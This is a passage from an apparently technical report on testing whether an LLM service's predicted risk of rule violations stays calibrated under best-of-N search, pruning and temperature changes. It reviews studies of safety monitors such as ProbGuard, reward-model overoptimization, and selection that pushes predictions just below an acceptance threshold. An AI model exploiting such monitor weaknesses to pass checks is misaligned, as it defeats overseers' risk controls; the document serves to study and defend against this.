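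Two fresh runs of the same setting won't produce the same outputs, a difference that replay avoids. Running the baseline twice shows how large this difference is. If the model is accessed through a commercial interface, its provider may also change it during the test, so alternating between arms is safer than finishing one before starting the next.

### Random discarding and discarded candidates

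Arm E discards as many candidates as the dose filter does, but at random. If the tester counts all of arm E's survivors, the violation rate at each predicted risk should match that of the unpruned pool, apart from sampling noise. A larger difference points to a mistake in the procedure. Arm E's ECE also shows how much of any increase in arm D's ECE comes from having fewer outputs. When the service returns one survivor per prompt, arms D and E choose from about the same total number of replies, so a difference between them reflects which replies the filter removed.

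Matching the count separately for each prompt can break the control. The number of survivors often varies between prompts, as in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), where it depends on the data even if the number of attempts is fixed, so the count carries information about difficulty. In the example with easy and hard prompts, suppose each prompt has eight candidates and a cut-off keeps only the low-risk ones. Of these, 6.5% are violations, as predicted. A control that randomly keeps the same number for each prompt retains far more candidates from easy prompts, and only 4.2% of its low-risk candidates are violations. The control would then be miscalibrated even though the pruning rule is not. Drawing the discards from all prompts together avoids this.

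The tester also needs verdicts on some discarded candidates. In the earlier dose-filter example, replies with a predicted risk of 10% had a violation rate of only 5.5% after filtering, and the surviving replies alone are consistent with two explanations. The filter may have caught 50 violations among the 95 replies it discarded, as it did in that example. Or the predictor may have overstated the risk from the start, and the filter may have discarded replies regardless of whether they violated, in which case only about 5 of the 95 are violations. A random sample of 20 discarded replies would contain about ten violations in the first case and about one in the second. The tester needs to know which explanation is right because a new calibration map fitted at the baseline would correct the predictor's own error but not the effect of the filter.

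If a system discards 31 of every 32 candidates, the tester can label one discarded candidate in ten and count each label ten times. If the system drops replies before they are finished, the tester has to let the model complete a random sample of them, because a half-written reply can't be given a final label.

### Why comparing ECE alone fails

The invented table of 1,000 outputs has an ECE of 2.9 points. Suppose the service discards all outputs with a predicted risk above 20%. This leaves the first two bins, which hold 600 and 250 outputs and have gaps of 1 and 4 points, and the ECE becomes

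(600/850) × 1 + (250/850) × 4 = 1.9 points.

This cut-off lowers the ECE by a third without changing the predicted risk or verdict of any remaining output. It changes only the distribution of scores, which Roelofs and colleagues explain is one of two independent features of a predictor that determine its true calibration error. The other is the curve relating scores to outcomes.

The ECE can also fall when predictions get worse at every level of risk. Suppose a wider search returns mostly outputs from the lowest bin:

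| Mean predicted risk | Baseline share of outputs | Baseline gap (points) | Wider-search share | Wider-search gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | +1 | 90% | +2 |
| 10% | 25% | +4 | 8% | +5 |
| 30% | 10% | +8 | 1.5% | +9 |
| 70% | 5% | −10 | 0.5% | −11 |

Every gap has grown by a point, but the ECE has dropped from 2.9 to 2.4.

The remedy is to use the same bin weights for both arms. If w_b is the weight of bin b, each arm's error is Σ_b w_b |v_b − r_b|. The error rises from 2.9 to 3.9 points with the baseline's shares as weights and from 1.4 to 2.4 with the wider search's shares, an increase of one point in both cases. For the cut-off at 20%, only the two lower bins have outputs in both arms. With common weights, the error in those bins is 1.9 points both before and after the cut-off is applied.

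Each bin's share of outputs in the setting to be deployed is usually the better weight, because it reflects the outputs that users will receive. Using the baseline's weights can also amplify noise. If the wider search returned 1,000 outputs, its top bin would hold only five, but they would get 5% of the weight.

The absolute gap between mean predicted risk and the violation rate is biased upward, more so in an arm with fewer outputs, and using the same bin weights in both arms doesn't remove this bias. It is therefore best to compare signed gaps bin by bin, with intervals from resampling whole prompts. Each resample should use the same prompts for both arms because their results are correlated. Comparing gaps instead of raw violation rates also accounts for differences between the arms in mean predicted risk within a bin.

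Running a significance test on each search setting doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes a comparison in which the test rejects perfect calibration for the model with the smaller estimated calibration error but not for the model with the larger one. It concludes that comparing two models by their raw estimates is unjustified.

### A regression across settings

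Bins divide the data into small groups, and a regression can combine them. Let logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds. For the arms that differ only in N, the tester fits

logit P(V = 1) = a + b logit(r) + c log₂N + d logit(r) log₂N.

A predictor that is calibrated at every N has b = 1 and the other coefficients equal to zero.

- a and b describe the baseline, because log₂N is 0 at N = 1. A positive a means that the predictor understates the risk of outputs to which it gives 50%.
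- If a is 0, a b below 1 means that its predictions are too extreme, so that low risks are too low and high risks too high.
- c is the change in the log-odds of a violation with each doubling of N, at a predicted risk of 50%.
- d is the change in the slope with each doubling. If it is negative, predictions become more extreme relative to the violation rates as N grows.

Suppose a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.1 and d = 0. At N = 32, after five doublings, the log-odds of a violation are 0.5 higher than predicted at every level of predicted risk. Outputs with a predicted risk of 5% then have a violation rate of 8%, and those with a predicted risk of 30% have a rate of 41%.

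Testing c alone can miss a serious change, because c is the change per doubling at a risk of 50%, and few services accept outputs that risky. At risk r, the change per doubling is c + d logit(r). If c = 0 and d = −0.05, nothing changes at 50%, but when N = 32, outputs with a predicted risk of 5% have a violation rate of 9.9%. The test should therefore use c + d logit(r) at the acceptance threshold, which is c − 2.94d for a threshold of 5%.

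Kängsepp and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They show that any family of calibration maps can be used to measure calibration by fitting it to the test data. In their experiments, logistic curves were typically closer to the true relation than binned diagrams. They also warn that a restrictive family gives a wrong estimate of the calibration error when the true curve lies outside it.

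The assumption of a steady change per doubling is the most likely to fail here. In the easy-and-hard example, the log-odds for the low-risk label rise by 0.24 from N = 1 to N = 2 but by only 0.03 from N = 8 to N = 32. A tester can check this assumption by replacing log₂N with a separate term for each breadth. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) offers another check that uses running sums of the prediction errors instead of bins. One of its two tests acts as a goodness-of-fit test for a logistic regression.

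Predicted risks of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so the tester has to move them slightly inward by an amount fixed in advance. N must be the planned number of candidates. Fu and colleagues' method stops generating once the answers agree strongly enough, so hard problems tend to get more traces. Using the number actually generated would mix the effect of a wider search with that of harder problems. The regression can include pruning rules in the same way as N, each with its own term and its own interaction with logit(r).

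### No change found, or no change that matters

Suppose that in the bin with a predicted risk of 5%, the baseline has 10 violations in 200 outputs and the wider search has 14 in 200. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +6.7 if the outputs are independent. This difference is not statistically significant, but the violation rate might still have more than doubled.

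With 250 violations in 5,000 outputs and 300 in another 5,000, the difference is 1 percentage point and the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. This change is statistically significant but may be too small to affect any decision. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a test will always reject perfect calibration if the sample is large enough, because real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly. According to the same review, tests that compare two models' calibration are much less common, because the differences that chance alone would produce are hard to work out.

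To show stability, the tester sets an equivalence margin in advance, the largest change the service could tolerate, and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the larger test shows that calibration is stable enough in this bin, and the smaller test is inconclusive. The standard version uses a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a rise and one for a fall.

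The margin should depend on the consequences of an error. If the service accepts 10,000 replies a month at a predicted risk of 5%, it expects 500 violations, and a 3-point rise in the actual rate would add 300. The margin for the 0.5% bin has to be much smaller, because the same rise would multiply its violations by seven.

An arm can also appear stable because it has hardly any outputs. In *Certified by Abstention*, the error among accepted answers exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of the random divisions at every breadth. But in most divisions no answers passed the threshold, so there were no errors to count. Each arm's results should therefore include the number of outputs in every bin.

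### How many prompts

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent outputs. For a rise from 5% to 8%, this is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,050 independent prompts per arm. All of them must have an output in the bin in question. If the bin receives a tenth of the returned outputs, the test needs about 10,500 prompts.

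| Aim | Outputs needed in the bin, per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 5% to 8% | 1,050 |
| The same, with a correction for 20 comparisons | 2,000 |
| Detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% | 11,200 |
| Show that a rate of 5% has changed by less than 3 points | 900 |
| Show that a rate of 5% has changed by less than 1 point | 8,100 |

The last two rows assume that the true change is zero. Any real change within the margin raises the number.

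Comparing the new arm with the predicted 5% instead of a baseline arm takes only about 480 outputs, because only the new arm's rate has sampling noise. However, a gap found this way may have existed before the search changed. In a replay, the arms share prompts and sometimes the winning candidate, so the estimated difference between their failure rates is usually more precise than the formula implies.

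Small tests can detect only large changes in the failure rate. With 75 outputs per arm, about half of the smaller problem set in *Certified by Abstention*, the failure rate would have to rise from 5% to about 20% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every output fell in the same bin.

Prompts may not be independent either, because several may concern the same contract or medicine. One of Zhao and colleagues' analyses has 2,720 responses from 90 cases in 76 groups of related source material. They compute their intervals for response selection by leaving out whole groups. For such data, the number of groups is a better guide to the size of the test than the number of responses.

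### Matching patterns to causes

Most patterns have more than one possible explanation, so the causes below are starting points for further checks.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same gap at a given predicted risk in every arm, including the baseline | The predictor was miscalibrated before the search changed |
| ECE changes, but the gaps within bins do not | Pruning changed the distribution of predicted risks |
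| ECE rises by the same amount with random discarding | The sample is smaller |
| Good calibration at N = 1, then more violations at the same predicted risk as N grows | A growing share of winners comes from hard prompts |
| A nearly flat reliability diagram at N = 1, and winners much riskier than predicted | Noise in the scores, which selection exploits |
| Survivors safer than predicted, discarded candidates riskier | The pruning rule detects violations that the predictor misses |
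| Survivors riskier than predicted, discarded candidates safer | The pruning rule removes mainly compliant outputs |
| No change in replay, but a change in fresh runs | Pruning or temperature altered the text itself |
| No change overall, but opposite changes in different groups of prompts | Errors that cancel, and may stop cancelling at another setting |
| A gap under an automatic checker that disappears with expert labels | Errors by the checker |

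## What happens to calibration when more candidates are searched

Zhuang and colleagues ran tests that resemble arms A to C of the plan for the medicines service. They kept each verifier fixed, generated more answers to the same problems, and checked how often the verifier's chosen answers were wrong. These tests produced their error rates of 8% for single answers and 22% for best-of-32 winners in the same band of predicted risk.

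### The gap in best-of-N tests

If the mean predicted risk in the 10–20% band is about 15%, the verifier overstated the risk of single answers by about 7 percentage points and understated the risk of the winners by about 7. A tester who looked only at the absolute gap between predicted and observed error rates would find no change between N = 1 and N = 32, although the observed rate had nearly tripled. At some N in between, the band would have looked perfectly calibrated.

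The 22% is close to the 24.4% error rate of single answers in this band on the hardest problems. If the error rates given earlier for the three difficulty levels still hold after selection, nearly nine in ten of the best-of-32 winners in this band must come from the hardest problems. This makes sense because a winner has a predicted risk of 10–20% only if the verifier gave none of the 32 answers to that problem a risk below 10%.

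The full set of tests covered nine verifiers: three of the company's own models, two decision models from other developers and four chat models. The problems were held-out variants of GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems), five arithmetic datasets that the company's models had not seen in training, and some reasoning tasks. N mostly ranged from 2 to 32.

Before measuring the effect of selection, the team fitted an ordinary calibration map on single answers, which removed errors already present at N = 1, such as the 7-point overstatement above. At N = 16, the verifiers still underpredicted the risk of the selected answers in 111 of 113 pairings of generating model and verifier. The underprediction grew with N in all 126 runs. On the unseen datasets, it ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 points across five verifiers and values of N from 2 to 32.

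A change in the mix of scores can't by itself create these overall signed gaps, but it could expose errors the map already had at some scores.

In ten further settings, a pipeline selected a candidate and then reasoned before reporting a final probability. With ordinary calibration, it still underpredicted risk by 2.1 to 7.3 points at the largest N.

The direction of the gap is too consistent for chance to be a plausible explanation, even though the 113 combinations share problems and models and so aren't independent. The size of the gap is harder to generalise, because the results come from the developer of three of the nine verifiers and almost all concern whether an answer is correct. Results may differ for safety rules. For example, if the model breaks a rule about equally often on all prompts, the prompts differ less in difficulty, so the shift towards hard prompts should be smaller.

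### Worse predictions and worse outputs

The returned outputs can improve even as the calibration gap grows. Let v_N be the violation rate of the returned outputs at breadth N and r_N their mean predicted risk. The overall signed gap is v_N − r_N. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the lowest predicted risk, so r_N cannot rise as N grows. If v_N also falls, but by less than r_N, the outputs improve while the predictions become less well calibrated, as in the earlier example of a service whose violation rate fell from 2% to 0.5% while its predicted risk fell to 0.1%.

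In that example, a team would be right to widen the search if it used the predictions only to choose an output. If it also used them to decide when to skip checks, it would let through five times as many violations as it expected.

Earlier research on best-of-N was mostly about v_N, the quality of the outputs. A reward model scores outputs by how much people would like them, and its score is a proxy for real quality. If a system selects too strongly on this proxy, it can end up with outputs that score higher but are worse, which is called reward-model overoptimization. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao and colleagues (2022) with measuring how this effect develops as N grows.

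If a predicted risk is overoptimized in this sense, v_N rises while r_N falls or stays the same, so the signed gap must grow and predictions become too low. The gap can also grow while v_N falls, so predictions can become too low without overoptimization. The results of Zhuang and colleagues at a fixed score are compatible with either better or worse outputs overall. A reward model's score can also be overoptimized when it isn't a probability, in which case calibration doesn't apply to it.

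The amount of selection grows slowly with N. *Certified by Abstention* describes it with an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of returned outputs differs from that of single outputs:

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The bound is 1.2 at N = 8, 2.5 at N = 32 and 4.5 at N = 256. At large N, each doubling adds about 0.7. This is one reason to expect that going from 32 to 64 candidates matters about as much as going from 16 to 32, and it supports using log₂N in the regression described earlier. The size of the calibration gap depends on what the predictor misses, so the bound doesn't determine it.

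### A proposition about a single task

Lovén and colleagues study an agent that states its confidence before acting and may act without approval only if that confidence is high enough. Their trilemma is that, when some tasks are too hard for the agent, no policy can always do all three of these things: choose the best action, report the true probability of success, and act without approval.

One of their propositions applies this setting to best-of-N. In terms of risk, it considers a task whose true risk is above the acceptance threshold, so that a correct prediction would never pass. It has three assumptions:

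- No two candidates have the same selection score.
- At least some candidates have a predicted risk low enough to pass the threshold.
- Among the candidates that pass, one with a lower predicted risk never gets a worse selection score.

Under these assumptions, the mean squared difference between predicted and true risk is, for every N, at least as large for winners that pass the threshold as for single candidates that pass it. This is because every prediction that passes is already too low, and selection favours lower predictions, which are further from the truth. If the selection score also ranks all candidates exactly by predicted risk, the error never shrinks as N grows, and it approaches the error at the lowest risk the predictor ever assigns.

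For example, suppose a task has a true failure risk of 30%, and the predictor gives each reply a risk spread evenly between 0 and 10%, below the 10% threshold. The mean predicted risk for a single reply is 5%. If the search selects the reply with the lowest predicted risk, that mean falls to 1.1% with eight replies and 0.3% with 32, while the true risk remains 30%.

The proposition's weak point is that it compares every prediction with the same true risk of 30%, even if the predictor can tell which replies are right. Suppose 70% of the replies to a prompt are right, and a perfect predictor gives those a risk of 0 and the others a risk of 1. Best-of-N would nearly always return a right reply with a predicted risk of 0. That prediction is off by 30 points by the proposition's measure, but it is calibrated in the usual sense because no reply with a predicted risk of 0 is wrong.

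The proposition is therefore most informative about cases where differences between the scores for one prompt are noise, as in the optimizer's curse. Zhuang and colleagues' fixed-score result allows some candidates to be better than others, and its effect comes from differences between prompts. A real search can be affected by both noise in the scores for one prompt and differences between prompts.

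The third assumption can fail too. The selector may give its highest score to a rare kind of reply whose predicted risk is realistic. A wide search will then find such replies more often, and the predictions for the selected replies can be closer to the truth than those for single candidates.

### An experiment in which best-of-32 improved the predictions

Lovén and colleagues also tested best-of-N with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. They used the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities as its confidence. In the control condition, where the selector had no incentive to pass a threshold, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 32 lowered the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. Two other small models also improved.

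This result is the opposite of what Zhuang and colleagues found, but the selector in this experiment had access to the correct answers. It returned the candidate whose predicted risk was closest to its actual verdict, and under that rule a larger pool can only lower the Brier score. A deployed service can't select this way because it doesn't have the verdicts when it chooses. The improvement disappeared when the selector picked a candidate at random.

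Another selector in the paper had no access to the answers and favoured the most extreme confidence. The replies it chose had a mean predicted risk of about 4%, and their Brier score at N = 32 was 0.60, slightly worse than that of single replies. The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, but this comparison suggests that the improvement came from access to the answers.

The main part of the experiment added a bonus for passing the threshold. At N = 32, the largest bonus raised the Brier score by 41% compared with no bonus, even though the selector still had access to the correct answers. With a threshold of 30% risk, the selected predictions clustered just below it. On tasks whose true risk was above the threshold, 66% of the selected replies had a predicted risk between 20% and 30%, compared with 19% of single replies. Such a cluster just under an acceptance threshold is a reason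 to suspect that the system is selecting outputs because they pass.

This selector violated the proposition's third assumption in 64% of the cases where it applied, so the experiment does not directly test the proposition. A second selector that satisfied the assumption by design also gave worse Brier scores when there was a bonus.

### Searching for high-risk candidates

A search can also keep the candidates that look most likely to fail, for example to find weaknesses in a model. The effects of selection should then reverse, making the survivors less likely to fail than predicted, for two reasons. Keeping the highest predicted risks favours candidates whose risk was overestimated. Among candidates with the same predicted risk, it also favours those from prompts whose other candidates look safe, because they are more likely to rank among the riskiest for their prompt.

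Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They took MMLU multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, generated rewrites meant to keep the task the same, and counted a wrong answer to a rewrite as a violation. The predictor was a logistic regression with three inputs: how strongly the model preferred the correct option in the original question, how much the rewrite changed the model's internal state at a late layer, and how much that change grew over the next two layers.

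The search covered 241 questions not used to fit the predictor. It began with four rewrites per question. In each of three rounds, it generated up to six variations of every surviving rewrite, removed those that failed an automatic suitability check, and kept the four with the highest predicted risk. The team set aside two low-risk rewrites per question as controls. They fixed the predictor and the choice of rewrites before looking at any of Qwen's answers to them, so the outcomes could not influence the search.

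They then revealed the answers to 4,335 rewrites, of which 648 (15%) were wrong. The violation rate rose from 12.6% in the initial set to 15.7%, 18.1% and 20.0% after the first, second and third rounds, compared with 2.5% among the controls. Resampling whole questions gave an interval of 13.5 to 21.7 points for the difference between the final set and the controls.

| Predicted risk | Observed violation rate | Smallest possible overprediction (points) |
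|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 0.36% | none |
| 5–10% | 5.11% | none |
| 10–25% | 11.21% | none |
| 25–50% | 19.28% | 5.7 |
| 50–75% | 39.54% | 10.5 |
| 75–100% | 57.40% | 17.6 |

The last column compares each observed rate with the lower edge of its bin. In the three highest bins, the observed rate is below even that edge, so the predictor must have overstated the risk there. It still ranked the rewrites well, with an AUROC of 0.905 for all the revealed rewrites and 0.886 within the final set. The 0.886 is high given that the search had already removed most of the rewrites that looked safe, which usually makes the rest harder to rank.

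Selection would produce overprediction, but the search should not be treated as the only cause here. Hu and colleagues had already applied the same predictor, without any search, to 604 rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading. The mean predicted risk was 10.0%, but only 2.5% of the answers were wrong. The predictor therefore overstated risk fourfold on a new kind of data even without selection.

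The search also used newly generated rewrites, whereas the team had fitted the predictor on published ones, so the change of data could explain some or all of the predictor's overprediction. The bins combine the controls with all search rounds. Separate bins for the initial and final sets would better show how much the search added, since both sets would have the same questions.

### Choosing an answer and its confidence from the same samples

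Some systems use the share of sampled answers that agree as their confidence. This share is too high on average if the system also uses the same samples to choose the answer, an effect known as the winner's curse. Wang and colleagues measured how much this effect matters in practice.

The experiment used 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models on three question-answering benchmarks, for 15 model-benchmark combinations. GPT-5.4 grouped answers with the same meaning, so that differences in wording didn't count as disagreement. One method used all 50 answers both to choose the most common one and to measure its frequency. The other used 25 answers to choose one and measured its frequency in the remaining 25, averaging over ten random splits.

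The held-out method had a lower ECE than the same-sample method in all 15 combinations, but by only 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points. A bootstrap test confirmed the difference in 11. The held-out method's ECE still ranged from 17 to 67 points, so the winner's curse accounts for a small part of the total error. Most of the error arises because the models repeat the same wrong answers. With Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same-sample method implied an average risk of 16.5%, but 52% of the answers were wrong.

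On questions where the two most common answers were close, the difference between the methods shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Quadrupling the samples therefore roughly halves this difference, but doesn't remove the rest of the miscalibration.

A lower ECE also doesn't prove that the held-out estimate of agreement is more accurate. The answer chosen from the smaller set of samples sometimes isn't the model's most common one, so the held-out frequency underestimates, on average, the most common answer's probability. For an overconfident model, this error brings the confidence closer to the actual accuracy. Wang and colleagues show that the held-out method gives an ECE closer to its value with unlimited samples only when the leading answers are nearly tied. With 50 samples, this means their probabilities differ by less than about 9 points.

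### Evidence for stable calibration

In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, two of the 113 combinations did not underpredict risk at N = 16, and the smallest gap on the unseen datasets was 0.8 points. A gap of that size might well be tolerable for a service that accepts answers at a predicted risk of 10%, but probably not for one that accepts them at 0.5%. The two exceptions don't establish stability, because they could be due to chance or to a calibration map that was too pessimistic for single answers.

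A moderate search can also improve the calibration of a predictor that overstates risk at N = 1, as in the 10% to 20% band, but only because the understatement introduced by search offsets the original overstatement.

The most promising result comes from *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. Its joint verifier, described earlier, was better calibrated on the answers it chose than its competitors were on theirs. The verifier's lead in best-of-N accuracy became larger from N = 16 onwards.

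A verifier can be better calibrated than its competitors at every N and still become less calibrated as N grows. Reliability diagrams for the same joint verifier on the same problems at N = 4 and N = 64 would show whether its calibration is stable.

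## Pruning while the output is still being generated

A best-of-N system finishes every candidate before it discards any, which wastes compute on replies that go wrong in the first sentence. Many systems therefore prune earlier by removing unlikely next tokens, stopping replies that look unsafe, or dropping the weaker branches of a search. Pruning during generation affects how a partial reply can end, so it changes the true risk that the predictor has to estimate, whereas selecting among finished outputs, whose text is already fixed, changes only which outputs the predictions apply to.

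### One step with three possible tokens

Suppose a reply in the medicines service has reached the words "The maximum dose is", and the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model then finishes the reply as usual, it states an excessive dose 1% of the time after the first token, 5% after the second and 40% after the third. The risk of the half-written reply is the average of these three risks, weighted by the token probabilities:

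0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.1%.

The same relation holds at every step. If π(t | s) is the probability of token t after the partial output s, then

R(s) = Σ_t π(t | s) R(s + t).

If the service allows only the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the risk becomes (0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5%) / 0.9, or 2.3%. A predictor calibrated to the first sampler would still give 6.1%, overstating the risk by a factor of 2.6. The text so far is identical in both cases, so a predictor that takes only the text as input gives the same estimate for both samplers.

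Changing the sampling temperature also moves the risk. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results.

| Sampling rule for this token | Token probabilities | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 6.1% |
| Two most likely tokens only | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 2.3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 2.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 9.9% |
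| Most likely token only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.0% |

Removing unlikely tokens doesn't always make a reply safer. If the third token instead began advice to ask a pharmacist, with no risk, removing it would raise the average risk from 2.1% to 2.3%. The table also shows pruning at only one step. The risks of 1%, 5% and 40% are averages over later tokens, so they would change too if the rule applied to the rest of the reply.

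A monitor that stops risky replies has a similar effect. Suppose the service estimates the risk again after the next token and stops any reply whose estimated risk is above 20%. It stops a tenth of the replies, and 2.3% of the rest turn out to be violations. The earlier estimate of 6.1% would be correct if no replies were stopped, but it is too high for the replies that reach a user.

The risk that a half-written reply will fail also depends on how many endings the model writes. Suppose the risk is 50% if the model finishes the reply once. If the model instead writes four independent endings and a perfect predictor chooses between them, the risk falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%, because all four endings would have to fail. A half-written reply therefore has no definite risk until someone specifies how the system will sample, prune and select from that point on. This is why the earlier test plan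 used fresh runs for the arm that drops half-written replies.

### ProbGuard

Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard to predict, from the first few tokens of a reply, the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. They produced the training data as follows:

1. A language model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
2. From that point, it writes 16 independent endings of up to 512 tokens each, at a temperature of 1.
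3. A learned judge, CalibEval, marks each finished reply as safe or unsafe.
4. The share of unsafe replies, C̃, becomes the training target for that opening.

ProbGuard receives the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far, so it also has information about tokens that the model could have chosen but didn't. Its training minimises the loss

−C̃ ln Ĉ − (1 − C̃) ln(1 − Ĉ),

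where Ĉ is its predicted risk. For a group of openings that ProbGuard can't tell apart, this loss is smallest when Ĉ equals their average target. Errors in individual targets therefore cancel out if there are enough examples and the targets are right on average.

The tests combined three language models with three sets of prompts and used the first ten tokens of each reply. ProbGuard's ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.099, and its Brier score from 0.004 to 0.069. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations, but in one of them ShieldHead, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 compared with 0.099). The abstract's claim of the best calibration in all nine therefore holds for the Brier score but not for ECE. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because most of the other methods were built to judge whether a text is unsafe, not to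 predict what share of its possible endings would be unsafe.

Both scores compare the predicted risk with the share of unsafe endings among 16, whereas the usual definitions use the verdict on a single output. This helps the ECE, because a bin's average share estimates the same violation rate as single verdicts would, with less noise. But it means the Brier score can't be compared with ordinary Brier scores. A predictor that correctly gave an opening a 50% risk would score 0.25 on average against single verdicts, but 0.016 against shares of 16 endings.

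The standard deviation of such a share is √(C(1 − C)/16), where C is the true risk. That is 12.5 percentage points at a risk of 50%, and 6 points at 6.1%. The relative error is largest at low risks, because the share can only be a multiple of 6.25%. At a true risk of 2%, 72% of openings have no unsafe ending among the 16 and get a target of zero. The others get a target at least three times the true risk.

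Huang and colleagues measured the noise by comparing small samples with a reference of 128 endings per opening. The root-mean-square difference was 7.1 points for 16 endings and 4.6 for 32. The decrease with sample size suggests that the small samples were part of the 128, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true error. Allowing for this overlap, a 16-ending estimate has a typical error of about 7.5 points. The square of that error is 0.0056, about 40% of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.0141 for the same language model and prompts. The rest of the Brier score implies that ProbGuard's own predictions were typically about 9 points from the true risk. That error hardly matters for spotting replies that are very likely to be harmful, but it is too large for a service that accepts replies at a predicted risk of 2%.

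Sampling more endings would reduce the sampling noise but not the judge's mistakes. On one labelled dataset, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of unsafe replies as unsafe, but also 5.8% of safe ones. If it made errors at those rates here, an opening with a true risk of 1% would get an average target of 6.7%. ProbGuard would learn this inflated figure, which would look accurate in the test because the test targets come from the same judge. To detect the problem, a tester would let the deployed system finish each reply once and have an independent checker label it.

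One part of the evaluation used a different judge, GPT-5. Huang and colleagues stopped replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, when ProbGuard's predicted risk after ten tokens was above a threshold. On one benchmark, the share of attacks that GPT-5 judged successful fell from 54% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that ProbGuard ranks openings well by risk, but little evidence that its probabilities are calibrated. The threshold was tuned on labelled data, and tuning would have found an equally good one if every prediction had been twice as high.

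### Failure rates at different temperatures

The three-token example shows that temperature can change risk, but not how large the change is for real models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* sent the same safety prompts to language models repeatedly at several temperatures. With Gemma-3N, a small open model, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. If a predictor used only the prompt and was calibrated at temperature 0, the model would fail 38% more often at temperature 1 than predicted.

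Another test covered four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, using about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. For GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma-3N, the changes in failure rate were modest compared with the uncertainty. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose.

The paper counts gibberish as a failure, so the fall doesn't show that GPT-OSS became safer. At temperature 0, 6.1% of the model's outputs were gibberish, and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse a request that the model should have refused. Even if the higher temperature had eliminated all the outputs in the second group, about 3 of the 5 points would have to come from less gibberish. A predictor could detect gibberish in finished outputs at any temperature, but if it has only the prompt or the first few tokens, it also needs the temperature to predict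 how often gibberish will occur.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores partial reasoning, such as the first three steps of a solution to a maths problem. These scores can determine which partial solutions a search continues. Developers often interpret a score between 0 and 1 as the probability that the finished solution will be correct, in which case one minus the score is the predicted probability of failure.

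Park, Greenewald and colleagues tested this interpretation with six language models in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem. After each step of each solution, the same model wrote eight new endings at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers used the share of wrong final answers as the estimated risk. The main reward model, from the Qwen family, mostly underestimated this risk. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which language model wrote the solutions. On 60 harder problems from AIME, an American school competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. In the worst case, underestimates accounted for 97% of the mean squared error.

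These errors occur because the reward model receives the problem and the partial solution, but not the identity of the model that will finish it or the sampling method. A weak model and a strong one can have very different chances of completing the same partial solution correctly, so a single score can't be right for both.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model separately for the language models, with 500 training problems. They also replaced its single output with three, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For the quantile β, the loss is

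β max(0, p̃ − q) + (1 − β) max(0, q − p̃),

where q is the prediction and p̃ is the share of correct endings. At β = 0.1, overestimating success costs nine times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore a cautious one, which the share of correct endings exceeds about 90% of the time.

The corrected model's median output had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.15 on MATH500 and 0.004 to 0.10 on AIME. The 0.004 was for a small Llama model that solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so a predictor could achieve almost the same ECE just by giving every partial solution a risk near 100%.

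The median also underestimates low risks. If every partial solution in a group has a true risk of 5%, eight endings are all correct 66% of the time, so the median share of wrong answers is zero and the loss is smallest for a predicted risk of zero. The same happens for any true risk below about 8%. ProbGuard's loss avoids this because the mean minimizes it. At the 10% quantile, the noise makes predictions too cautious. If every partial solution in a group has a true risk of 10%, the best prediction from eight endings is a risk of 25%.

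### Using predicted risk to set the search budget

Park and colleagues used the cautious quantile to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt independently fails with probability r, the chance that all N fail is r^N. To make at least one success likely with probability C, the system needs

N = ln(1 − C) / ln r

attempts, rounded up. For C = 99%, this is 7 attempts at a risk of 50% and 44 at a risk of 90%. If the predictor gives 50% when the true risk is 90%, the system stops after 7 attempts, and the chance of at least one correct solution is only 52%.

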